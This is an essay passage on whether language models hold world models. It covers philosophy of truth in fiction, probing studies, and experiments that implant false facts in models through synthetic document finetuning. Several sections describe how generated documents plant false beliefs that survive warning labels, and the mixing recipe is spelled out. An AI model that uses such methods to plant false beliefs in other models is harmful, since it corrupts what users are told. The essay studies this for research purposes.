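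Sutskever himself doubts that current training produces deep understanding. In the later interview with Patel, he says models generalise dramatically worse than people. As an example, he describes a coding assistant that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second.

### One model or many fragments

Even a network that has learned a lot about the actual world may not have learned it as one connected model. In *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a post from the GPT-4 era, Manheim argues that language models contain many implicit models and switch between them according to context, without any clear sign of the switch. When a reader asked whether he meant they had no world model at all, he replied that they have "a bunch of fragments".

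Having several models isn't a fault in itself. Manheim notes that a biologist thinks about hormones without simulating every molecule, and that nobody chooses a restaurant using quantum physics. But people usually know which model applies. As a sign that language models lack this ability, he mentions that one could answer a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books. A critic, a physicist, replied that the answer had explicitly placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, and that he would have tried to answer too.

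Manheim also points to invented citations, which he attributes to models playing whatever role the context suggests. The critic blamed post-training that rewards attempting an answer over saying "I don't know". Manheim's examples don't show which of them is right, and he agreed that his account doesn't explain everything.

The argument itself, however, gives a reason to expect a fragmented model of the world. The networks that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained on independent processes tended to keep a separate belief about each, which is far more compact than a joint belief about all of them. If training favours compact representations, a model may keep facts about chemistry apart from facts about Australian politics, because few documents depend on both. The connections between areas would then be weakest where text seldom requires them, and a model could be accurate within each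 area but contradict itself on a question that spans two.

### What a world model would leave open

If every premise holds and the fragments join up, the argument establishes that a good enough predictor has a model of the actual world it can use to make predictions, but not that it will tend to assert what that model contains. When predicting the careless posts from the earlier example, a network that represents Canberra as the capital with complete certainty still minimises its loss by giving Sydney a probability of 0.45. So a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions such as TruthfulQA doesn't by itself show that the network lacks the right answer.

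Sutskever made the same point to Huang. Pretraining, he said, teaches a network how a random piece of text from the internet would continue. It does not specify the behaviour that developers want, and a truthful assistant requires additional training. That training can also push a model's output away from its best prediction. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a dirty joke. ChatGPT may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word and still give a different punchline, because its developers trained it not to swear.

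## Fiction and the worlds that stories describe

Most of what is true in a story is never stated. None of the Sherlock Holmes stories mentions that Holmes has a liver, but readers assume he has one, and so would anyone who continued the series. A model that predicts the next chapter has to fill in such unstated facts, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how readers do it.

### The story plus a default

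The sentence "Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is false of the real London, where no such person lived. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treated it as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" and asked what makes the longer sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains why two simple answers fail. The first counts only what the text states, so it leaves out unstated facts, such as that Holmes has a liver, and includes whatever a mad or dishonest narrator claims. The second adds every truth about the real world to the text, which leads to contradiction because no famous detective called Holmes really lived in Baker Street.

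Lewis's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. He considers only the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and compares how much they differ from ours. On his Analysis 1, a statement is true in the fiction if some such world where it holds is closer to the actual world than every such world where it fails. In effect, we change only what the story requires. Nothing in the stories requires Holmes to lack a liver, so in the fiction he has one. Its exact size is undetermined, because no particular size brings a world closer to ours.

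In Analysis 2, Lewis replaces the actual world with all the worlds in which every overt belief of the author's community is true. A belief is overt if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. A statement is true in the fiction if it passes the test of Analysis 1 with each of these worlds in place of the actual one.

Kendall Walton, another philosopher, reached a similar pair of rules in 1990 without using possible worlds. He treats a story as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a tree stump that children agree to regard as a bear. What is true in the story is what players of the game are supposed to imagine. Both rules start from the truths that are evident in the work itself, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Under Walton's reality principle, *q* is also true in the story if and only if *q* would have held had *p*₁ to *p*ₙ held. Under his mutual belief principle,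 *q* is also true in the story if and only if the author's society openly and mutually believed that *q* would have held in those circumstances.

The best-known version in literary theory is the principle of minimal departure. Ryan (1980) stated in *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure* that when we interpret any message about an alternate world, we take that world to be as close as possible to the reality we know. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* illustrates this with a winged horse, which readers imagine as an ordinary horse except for its wings. The entry equates the principle with Walton's reality principle. But "the reality we know" could also mean what readers believe about reality, which is a third possible default.

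### A snake on a bell-rope

The two main defaults give different answers when the author's science was wrong. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" (1892), Holmes concludes that a "swamp adder" killed a woman by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper. A passage that Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reproduces points out that this viper is not a constrictor, so it lacks the kind of movement needed to climb a rope. (The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a constrictor, which reverses the point and is a small example of a falsehood in a reliable source.)

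If the default is the actual world, the snake must have reached its victim some other way, and Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis notes that nothing in the story quite establishes that he was right. Most readers would find it absurd that Holmes was wrong, and Analysis 2 avoids this result because nothing the Victorian public believed ruled out a swamp adder climbing a rope. But relying on shared belief also has odd results. Because Victorian England was overtly theistic, Analysis 2 implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that leaves the question open.

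| Question | Default is the actual world | Default is the community's overt beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does Holmes live in the capital of Great Britain? | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly how many hairs did Napoleon have at Austerlitz, in the Holmes stories? | The actual number | Left open |
| Was Holmes right about the snake? | No | Yes |
| Does God exist in a Victorian novel that takes no position? | Only if God actually exists | Yes |
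| Do zombies run, in a zombie story that doesn't say? | Probably no answer | Probably no answer |

The last row depends on genre. Zombies in one story stumble because zombies in other stories do, and neither reality nor shared beliefs about reality determine how they would move. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) discusses a similar case, a dragon called Scrulch who can breathe fire in his own tale because readers have learned from other tales what dragons do. Lewis compares the audience to students of history, who combine several sources.

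Philosophers have not settled on one rule for what is true in a story. Walton regards both of his principles as rules of thumb. García-Carpintero defends Lewis's account, provided it includes the idea of combining several storytellers. The chapter *Fictional truth* defends the reality principle against the many counterexamples to it.

### Which default predicts the next page

To predict a story's next page, a language model needs the default assumptions that the writer used, which can differ between stories. Suppose a novelist in 1955 gives a banker a stomach ulcer and sends him to live quietly in the country. Doctors then generally blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and researchers didn't show until the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose also that the ulcer heals in 90% of such novels but would heal in only 30% of such cases in reality (these figures are invented). A model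 that uses the medical facts and gives healing a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of about 1.12 on the outcome. A model that uses the beliefs of 1955 and gives healing a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33.

So next-token prediction favours something close to the mutual belief principle, but with the individual writer's beliefs and the genre's habits in place of what everyone openly believed. The philosopher Gregory Currie proposed nearly the same rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a statement is true in a fiction if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the "fictional author" believes it. This author is a character whom readers construct as the teller of the story, using the text and what they know about the community it came from. Critics see no need to assume such a person for every story. But a predictor already has to infer a text's source,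 and the mixture rule would give weight to several possible tellers at once.

This makes fiction less remote from the actual world than its small share of true sentences suggests. Novels differ in their invented people and places, but realistic novels of the same period agree on most other matters. Their characters need food and sleep, and have to leave one place to arrive in another. As in the earlier calculation with ten sources, a model can save space by storing a single copy of what the novels share. Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, reports a similar view from theories of fiction, that no fictional world can be totally fictional.

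A reader, or a model, can also learn facts from this background. Lewis imagines an understanding between author and readers that the fiction will not depart from what the author believes about general questions. But he warns that a story can also spread error, because the author may be mistaken or may exploit the readers' trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, for example, that the public probably had no belief about whether swamp adders climb ropes until they read the Holmes story and trusted Conan Doyle.

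### Liars and contradictions

When a narrator is unreliable, what the narrator claims can differ from what is true in the story. Lewis's example is an Australian song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything, including riding, branding and shearing. Lewis looks for the worlds in which the teller really is doing what the singer pretends to do, and in those worlds Dave is lying. A model needs Dave's boasts to predict the next verse, but it needs the truth about his work to predict a scene in which another stockman describes the same day. Lewis admits that he can't explain how pretending to be Dave pretending to tell the truth differs from pretending to be Dave telling the truth.

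Contradictory stories are harder for an account based on possible worlds. Conan Doyle placed Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another, though Watson had only one wound. No possible world fits both descriptions, so Lewis's original definition would make every statement true in the Holmes stories. He first proposed the method of intersection, which divides such a fiction into consistent versions and accepts only what is true in all of them. Under this method, it is true that Watson has a wound, but not true that it is in the shoulder or that it is in the leg. Lewis later preferred the method of union, which accepts whatever is true in at least one consistent fragment. Under that method, it is true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that it is in both.

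A probabilistic predictor works much like the method of union. At the start of a new Holmes story, it might give "shoulder" and "leg" substantial probability each, and almost none to a sentence that puts a wound in both. Once the story has mentioned the shoulder, a good predictor will give "shoulder" the higher probability when the wound comes up again.

Even this treatment doesn't suit stories that are about a contradiction. The philosopher Graham Priest wrote one about a box that is both empty and not empty. Lewis thought we should not expect a useful notion of truth in such blatantly impossible fiction. Most later writers disagree, and *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto) extends Analysis 2 by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. A language model can predict a story like Priest's without settling this disagreement. It has to give probabilities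 to sentences about the box, and those can be accurate even if no state of affairs would make all the sentences true. So a model that continues such a story well is probably tracking claims and how characters react to them rather than one consistent situation.

### Characters as things that a model generates

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives an influential account of what a language model does when it writes a story. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern how objects move but are not objects. On this view, the prompt sets up a situation, and the model is a learned rule for how the text develops from there. The rule generates the characters, which janus calls simulacra. A model that writes a murderer's confession need not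 share the murderer's aims, and it can write an honest witness equally well a few lines later.

The comparison with physics works less well for the state that the rule acts on. A real drawer's contents are there before anyone opens it, but when Holmes opens a drawer, the text so far may not determine what is inside, and the model may not have selected an object until it generates the word "revolver".

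Ryan Greenblatt (2023) makes a related objection in *Two problems with "Simulators" as a frame*. He argues that what janus calls a simulation corresponds to a distribution over the many processes that might have produced the text, involving many different people, rather than to a single simulated reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers of fiction similarly tend to take "the world of the story" to mean a set of truths, or a set of possible worlds that all fit the story, because a single world would have to settle details the story leaves open, such as the size of Holmes's liver.

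Greenblatt's other objection is that a system can be good at prediction but bad at generating plausible text. For example, a detective novel might have five suspects and clues that, read carefully, identify exactly one of them. A model that can't follow the clues minimizes its expected loss by giving each suspect a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 1.6 on the name. This prediction accurately reflects the model's uncertainty. But if the model writes the ending, it will pick the wrong culprit four times out of five, and the result won't read like a finished detective novel.

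These objections count against the idea that each text describes one complete world, but they don't show that the narrated world is nothing more than the text's words. In the beaker experiments that Andreas describes, the network tracked facts about an invented situation that the text didn't state. The evidence supports the view that the network keeps a partial record of things that matter for the next sentences, such as which beaker is empty. The experiments didn't require it to represent the room the beakers were in.

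### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

A model has to recognise that a text is fiction before it can choose a default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no feature of style or syntax separates fiction from non-fiction. Novelists can add footnotes, journalists can borrow the techniques of novels, and a novel could happen to be entirely true. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", a largely invented article by Janet Cooke that won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. A model has to combine many weak cues, much as the philosopher Stacie Friend suggests we classify works by weighing features standard for each genre.

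Names are one such cue. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether models separate well-known fiction from fact when a statement appears with no story around it, in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They used true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about names a program had invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The invented names should be new to any model, while many of the fictional ones probably occur in its training text.

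For each of sixteen open models, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many true statements it classified differently. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real activations.

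| Group relabelled as true | Cities (% of judgments changed) | Medicines (%) | Word meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar invented statements | 4.8 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Familiar fiction | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Random numbers | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Familiar fiction disturbed the boundary far less than the unfamiliar inventions did, and about as little as meaningless numbers. (The counts published with the 8.2% figure give 9.0%, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The distances between groups of activations help explain the difference. For cities, the average distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for the invented ones and 2.28 for fiction. A probe can put a distant group on the "true" side with little effect on the statements it already classifies. To do the same with a group that lies among the true and false statements, it may have to move the boundary through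 them.

A later version of the paper, which covers 21 models, found a much smaller effect than the 40.6% suggested. The median share of true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true was below 8%, whereas the earlier counts for word meanings, pooled over all the models, give about 47% by the same measure. The contrast between invention and fiction is clearer in a new test of the models' answers. The researchers used the prompt to tell the models to treat statements from one group as true, then asked about real facts. On cities and word meanings, the models withdrew 49 to 67% of their earlier correct judgments after invented statements, compared with 17 to 34% after fictional ones.

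Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. They estimated familiarity from the probabilities that models gave to the key words in each statement. These were highest for true and false statements, lower for fiction and lowest for inventions. Spelling could also explain the difference, because the fictional vocabulary includes Dothraki and Na'vi, languages created for a television series and a film, and its letter patterns differ from those of the factual statements. The later version therefore added invented names built from the letter patterns of the fictional ones. These names also made the models' answers less stable, often more than real fiction did, so spelling is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

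The experiment can't show whether models have a general marker for fiction or have only learned to associate names like Bikini Bottom with cartoons, because most of the fictional statements were familiar and the unfamiliar statements came without any sign of being fiction. A better test would use the opening of an unpublished novel, with new names but obvious signs that it is a story. If the activations for its claims also lay far from those for true statements, familiar names could not be the reason.

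The probe also doesn't directly test for truth within a story. The researchers relabelled only the fictional statements that are correct in their own fiction, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas", and not incorrect ones such as "Smallville is located in Virginia". This changed 5.8% of the judgments about word meanings and 1.0% of those about cities, slightly less than relabelling all the fiction did, but those judgments concern real facts. To find out whether a model represents what Lewis's phrase "in the fiction" adds, researchers would have to train a probe to tell the Kansas statement from the Virginia one, and others like them, and check whether it also works on stories it has not seen.

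## Whether a claim stays attached to the label "fiction" or "false"

A label such as "The following story is invented" can appear in a language model's prompt or in its training data. If the label is in the prompt, the model has it as input when it answers. If the label was in a training document, the model later answers without the label or the story in its input, using weights that training on the document changed. A model can treat a story as fiction when the prompt labels it and still fail to do so when only the training document did.

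The training objective doesn't determine whether a model keeps a claim attached to the label "false". Suppose every document in a set begins with a warning that its contents are false, followed by a report that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. To predict these reports, a model has to give "Sheeran" a high probability after the warning. The loss on these documents doesn't depend on how the model would answer a plain question about the race, so a model that has stored "Sheeran won" can have the same loss as one that has stored "the claim that Sheeran won appears in documents with this warning". Only experiments can show which of the two training tends to produce.

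### Writing a false fact into a model

The experiments use synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted a recipe that Anthropic researchers published earlier that year. They start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document that world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes particular documents, writes them and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with as many ordinary web pages and continue training a chat model on the mixture. One false claim they used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

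A model might only repeat such a claim, so Slocum and colleagues test how deeply the model has absorbed it. They check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also check whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, for example when they tell it that it was finetuned on something false, or when a second model argues against the claim for four turns. Finally, they apply probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to the model's activations.

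For most of their 24 false facts, the finetuned models behaved much as they do with real knowledge. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic science or history. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. "Belief" here is therefore shorthand for several tendencies that usually occur together.

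When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to pretend that a false description was true, it gave the false answers to direct questions but often abandoned them when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models mostly kept their false answers when told to do the same, so they were probably not just pretending.

The models' activations did sometimes differ between implanted falsehoods and truths. In a smaller model, a probe trained specifically to separate the two identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The probe relied partly on a feature associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the network may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the generated documents also contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable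 difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted claims.

### Documents that deny their own content

Slocum and colleagues had also noticed that a disclaimer at the top of each document didn't stop models from adopting the claim. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this with much heavier warnings and named the result Negation Neglect. They used six invented claims:

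- Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics.
- Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python.
- Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and killed 3,430 people.
- Twitter reversed its change of name to X after 14 days.
- Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four.
- A man called Brennan Holloway, whom the researchers made up, works as a dentist.

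They generated documents that presented a claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the content was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In a stronger version, they also put a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, including open questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank questions and conversations in which the user pushed back. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

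| What the model received | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on documents that also gave the correct facts | 39.9 |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0 and 7 |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3 |

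The model mostly answered in line with the warnings when the documents were in its prompt, but after training on the same documents, it asserted the claims almost as often as if there had been no warnings. Putting a warning around every relevant sentence gave a similar result. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

The researchers also labelled the claims as fiction in some documents and as having a 3% chance of being true in others. The smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims rose from 12% to above 97% with every label they tried. In Lewis's terms for stories, the model learned the claims without the prefix "in the fiction".

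Denials worked when they were part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". These tests used new documents that treated the claim as a myth throughout, so the position of the word "not" was not the only difference from the other documents. The 7% in the table comes from the claim that Holloway was a dentist. The trained model denied this in open answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%. Repeated denials had apparently led the model to associate the name with the profession without asserting the connection.

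Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the documents and still reject the claim. They trained the smaller Qwen model on heavily flagged documents about Vesuvius, together with answers to 150 questions meant to keep it denying the eruption. The model still rejected the claim, and its loss on unseen flagged documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value that training reached without the answers. But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose.

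Both solutions therefore fit the documents equally well, but training moves toward the one that treats the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. They accept that this is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't show where the bias comes from.

In a short experiment not included in the paper, the researchers placed a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message before each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The models then didn't adopt the claim at all. A likely reason is that a model can copy the details from the paragraph, so it gains little by storing them in its weights. A warning that the next text is false doesn't reveal what the text will report, so the model still has to learn that the winner's name will be Sheeran.

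### Comparisons with Bayesian reasoning and human memory

Some readers objected that a denial can be a good reason to become more confident in a claim. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a mayor met a certain developer in a certain car park last Tuesday, and that the mayor's office would issue a detailed denial with probability 0.1 if they had met and 0.00001 if they hadn't (the numbers are invented). After the denial, the probability that they met is roughly 1%, about ten thousand times higher than before.

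This explains why a strange denial might make someone slightly suspicious, but not why a model would then assert the claim in nearly every answer. As another reader pointed out, it also doesn't explain why a model would treat "The following is false: Sheeran won" so differently from "Sheeran did not win".

A better Bayesian objection is that the finetuning may not approximate Bayesian learning. According to one theory, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, does so when the steps are small and the data is well mixed. Finetuning on thousands of documents about one claim may be far from those conditions. The researchers agreed that lower learning rates and more varied data were worth testing. They had found little change when they varied the size of the adapter, a small set of added weights that they trained instead of the whole network, but they had not tried training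 all the weights.

Other readers doubted that people are so different from models. Repetition can make a false statement feel more true, and someone who has never heard of Sheeran might later half-remember him as an athlete. But people also learn about abandoned scientific theories at school without adopting them. One of the researchers said that, as far as he knew, warnings like theirs cancel the effect of repetition in people, though he was unsure whether the studies covered long-term memory. The dentist example seems closest to what happens in people, because the model kept an association that it didn't state.

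### Is Harry Potter real?

If finetuning can detach a claim from its label, it might also weaken labels that a model already has. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured this by giving a model questions such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?" and starting its reply with "It is". Apart from a correction for answers of different lengths, the model's score for a name is

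*P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional)),

averaged over seven wordings and several system prompts. The names were of 50 real things, 49 well-known fictional ones and 47 that the researchers had made up. "Separation" is the average score of the real names minus the average score of one of the other groups.

The researchers finetuned chat models on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, whose AI assistant had an unusual habit, such as bringing up animal welfare. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, yet Qwen3-14B's score for him rose from 1% to 55%. Its score for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this loss of separation "reality drift".

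In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) applied a version of the measure that uses three wordings to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each finetuned on a different false fact. The table gives separation in percentage points before and after finetuning.

| Study and model | Real vs known fiction, before | After | Real vs invented, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
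| Nutter and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 38.6 | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Nutter and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.5 | 50.3 | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| Nutter and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.3 | 90.3 | 83.8 | 77.0 |
| Sutradhar and Roger, Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 62.0 |

Invented names lost more separation than famous fiction in every row. This fits Dies and colleagues' finding that models represent familiar fiction far from true statements but unfamiliar inventions close to them. In Sutradhar and Roger's models, the average score for invented names rose from 0.8% to 34.3%, while the score for known fiction reached only 6.3%. The models still rated real things as real with high confidence.

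The 55% for Harry Potter probably overstates the damage, because the score compares only two possible answers. On four of the seven wordings, the unmodified Qwen3-14B typically gave those two answers a combined probability of less than 5%. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models write replies and had another model judge them. By this method, finetuned Qwen3-14B treated known fiction as real in about 30% of the replies that took a position, compared with 53% by the original score. For made-up names, the two methods gave similar results, at 58% and 60%.

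The documents' content may also matter. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-14B on five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims, separation between real and made-up names fell only to 67.4. Most of those claims concern people and places that exist, whereas the Nexus documents train a model to treat an unfamiliar company as real, and it could easily come to treat other unfamiliar names the same way. The training recipes also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

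Stating the claim in the prompt limited the drift, much as it prevented belief in Mayne and colleagues' short experiment. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about thousands of false facts, and put a prompt before each document that stated its false fact. Separation between real and invented names was 84.2 in this model, against an average of 62.0 in the models trained on a single fact without such prompts.

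### Why Hogwarts stays fictional

These results make it puzzling that language models ordinarily treat Harry Potter as fiction. Before finetuning, Qwen3-14B gives Harry Potter a 1% score for being real. Yet the novels describe Hogwarts as a working school for thousands of pages, with little more than a title page to mark them as fiction. If training always discarded such labels, models would treat Hogwarts as a real school.

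The most convincing explanation is that much other text depends on Hogwarts being fictional. An article about filming locations, an interview with the author or a review of the fourth book would make little sense if the school existed, so a model that treats Hogwarts as real will predict such text badly. But in the flagged Sheeran documents, the body of the report reads exactly as it would if he had won. The model must also predict the warnings, but it can learn that documents of this type contain warnings without connecting them to the race. As with the lying estate agent and the mistaken blogger, the model needs to learn a distinction only where it affects the text being predicted.

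Mayne and colleagues' results support this explanation. Belief in the claim fell by more than half when the documents also named the real winner, Noah Lyles, which gave them some content that depended on the claim being false. Belief fell close to zero when the documents treated the claim as a myth throughout. One of the researchers also recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, the final belief rate was near zero. The web contains a similar mixture for a famous novel, with some documents telling the story and others discussing it as a story.

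Variety in the training documents probably helps a model learn a claim. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent events and describe each one in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They mixed these into ordinary web text at a rate of 5% and tested whether models could answer questions about the events. Accuracy improved least when the training text was a structured list of the facts, even though a list states them most directly. Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of documents at 40,000 and found that more varied documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but greatly improved its use of a claim in tasks only indirectly related to it.

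Neither experiment varied the evidence about whether the events were fictional. The experiments suggest that whatever varied documents have in common carries over to other contexts. This includes the fact that Hogwarts is fictional, whereas in the documents about Sheeran's medal, the part that varies is the story of the win.

The amount and timing of the text may matter too. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about imaginary subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining of OLMo, an open model. Each encounter raised the probability the model gave to the details, and that gain then faded until the next encounter. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases but were forgotten faster. A label that recurs throughout pretraining therefore has an advantage over one that appears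 in a single burst. But the amount of labelling can't be the whole explanation, because the most heavily flagged Sheeran documents contained far more denials than most web pages about Hogwarts do.

Larger models have the problem too, since the main Negation Neglect result comes from a model with 397 billion parameters. Size may do more to protect labels that a model already has. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, still separated real things from known fiction, but Nutter and colleagues tested it with only one training run, and the training instilled the intended belief less strongly than in the smaller models.

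The order of training affects reality drift. When Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the Nexus documents and then post-trained it, the model still treated the company as real, but its score for made-up names was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model not trained on the documents. Finetuning on the documents after post-training caused much more drift, so part of that drift probably comes from overwriting what the model had learned in post-training about answering questions on made-up names. Their post-training used about 200,000 examples, which is small by commercial standards.

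That experiment doesn't show whether an early label would stay attached to its claim, because it didn't test documents flagged as false. A direct test would include flagged documents about many claims throughout pretraining, along with other documents that treat the same claims as false, so that a model could learn what the flags imply. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this in finetuning and got mixed or negative results.

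Retracted scientific papers are close to a natural experiment. Journals often leave them online with a notice at the top, so the training text may contain a full argument for a finding under a single warning. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated the retracted finding when asked about the subject, but said the study had been retracted when asked about the study itself. They didn't pursue this because the training data may also include copies without the notice and articles discussing the retraction.

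## Many writers with incompatible beliefs

A retraction notice contradicts the paper below it within a single document, but contradictions are more often between documents. Each document is fairly consistent because one person with one set of beliefs wrote it for a purpose. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas argues that a network trained on such documents can predict them better by inferring what each writer believes and wants. He thinks existing networks sometimes do this, though only roughly.

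### From beliefs and desires to text

Andreas starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model. In this model, an agent has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires about its future states. Together these lead the agent to form an intention, and an intention to communicate leads to a text. The lying estate agent from the earlier example believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and wants to impress a foreign buyer, so he intends to make the buyer think the capital is Sydney and writes that it is.

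If *B*, *D*, *I* and *U* stand for the beliefs, desires, intention and text (or "utterance"), the probability of a text is

*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*(*B*, *D*) *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*) *p*(*U* | *I*),

where the sum covers every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. This is the mixture of sources again, with each source split into parts. A predictor sees only *U* and has to work backwards.

Splitting a source into parts helps with writers who are rare in the training data. Andreas's example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so the training data may not contain the argument. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such a person would believe.

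The model leaves out a good deal. Andreas notes that emotions also affect what people write and that some text comes from automated processes with no intentions.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to show that a network can learn this kind of structure without being told about it. The encyclopedia's A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. An article consists of ten propositions that its author believes, and nothing in it identifies the author.

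Andreas generated 10,000 articles, trained an LSTM with 512 activation values on them, and then sampled new articles from the network. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. Like the training articles, the new ones contradicted one another, but most of them kept to the beliefs of one type.

A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles, which is probably about as accurate as any method could be. If each token is a whole proposition and the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, an O-type author's first five propositions will all come from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. An ideal reader would guess wrong only in those cases. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

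Andreas also set the network's starting activations to their average over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. So the activations carried information about the author, and changing them affected what the network wrote.

The experiment shows that a network can separate writers by content alone, even when the collection contradicts itself. It doesn't test how well this works for rare writers, because each type of writer supplied thousands of articles, while some viewpoints on the web appear in only a few documents. Andreas also knew what each article's author believed, so he could train a probe to find that information. Researchers can't do this in the same way for web text.

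The encyclopedia's authors have no desires and list their beliefs at random, so the experiment can't test whether a network distinguishes a liar from someone who is mistaken. Nothing makes the A-type propositions more true than the B-type ones. A network trained on text by real writers might learn that one group's claims also help it predict football scores and instrument readings, but this network had no such evidence.

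Product reviews are a natural version of the encyclopedia, since reviewers contradict one another but each review usually expresses one attitude. OpenAI's researchers found a unit in their network trained on Amazon reviews that predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote correspondingly positive or negative reviews.

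Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the questions. This suggests that the model had already encoded some of the answers it had been getting wrong. Later experiments started from this result and tested whether truthful writers form a persona that a model can detect.

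### Whether the whole model believes anything

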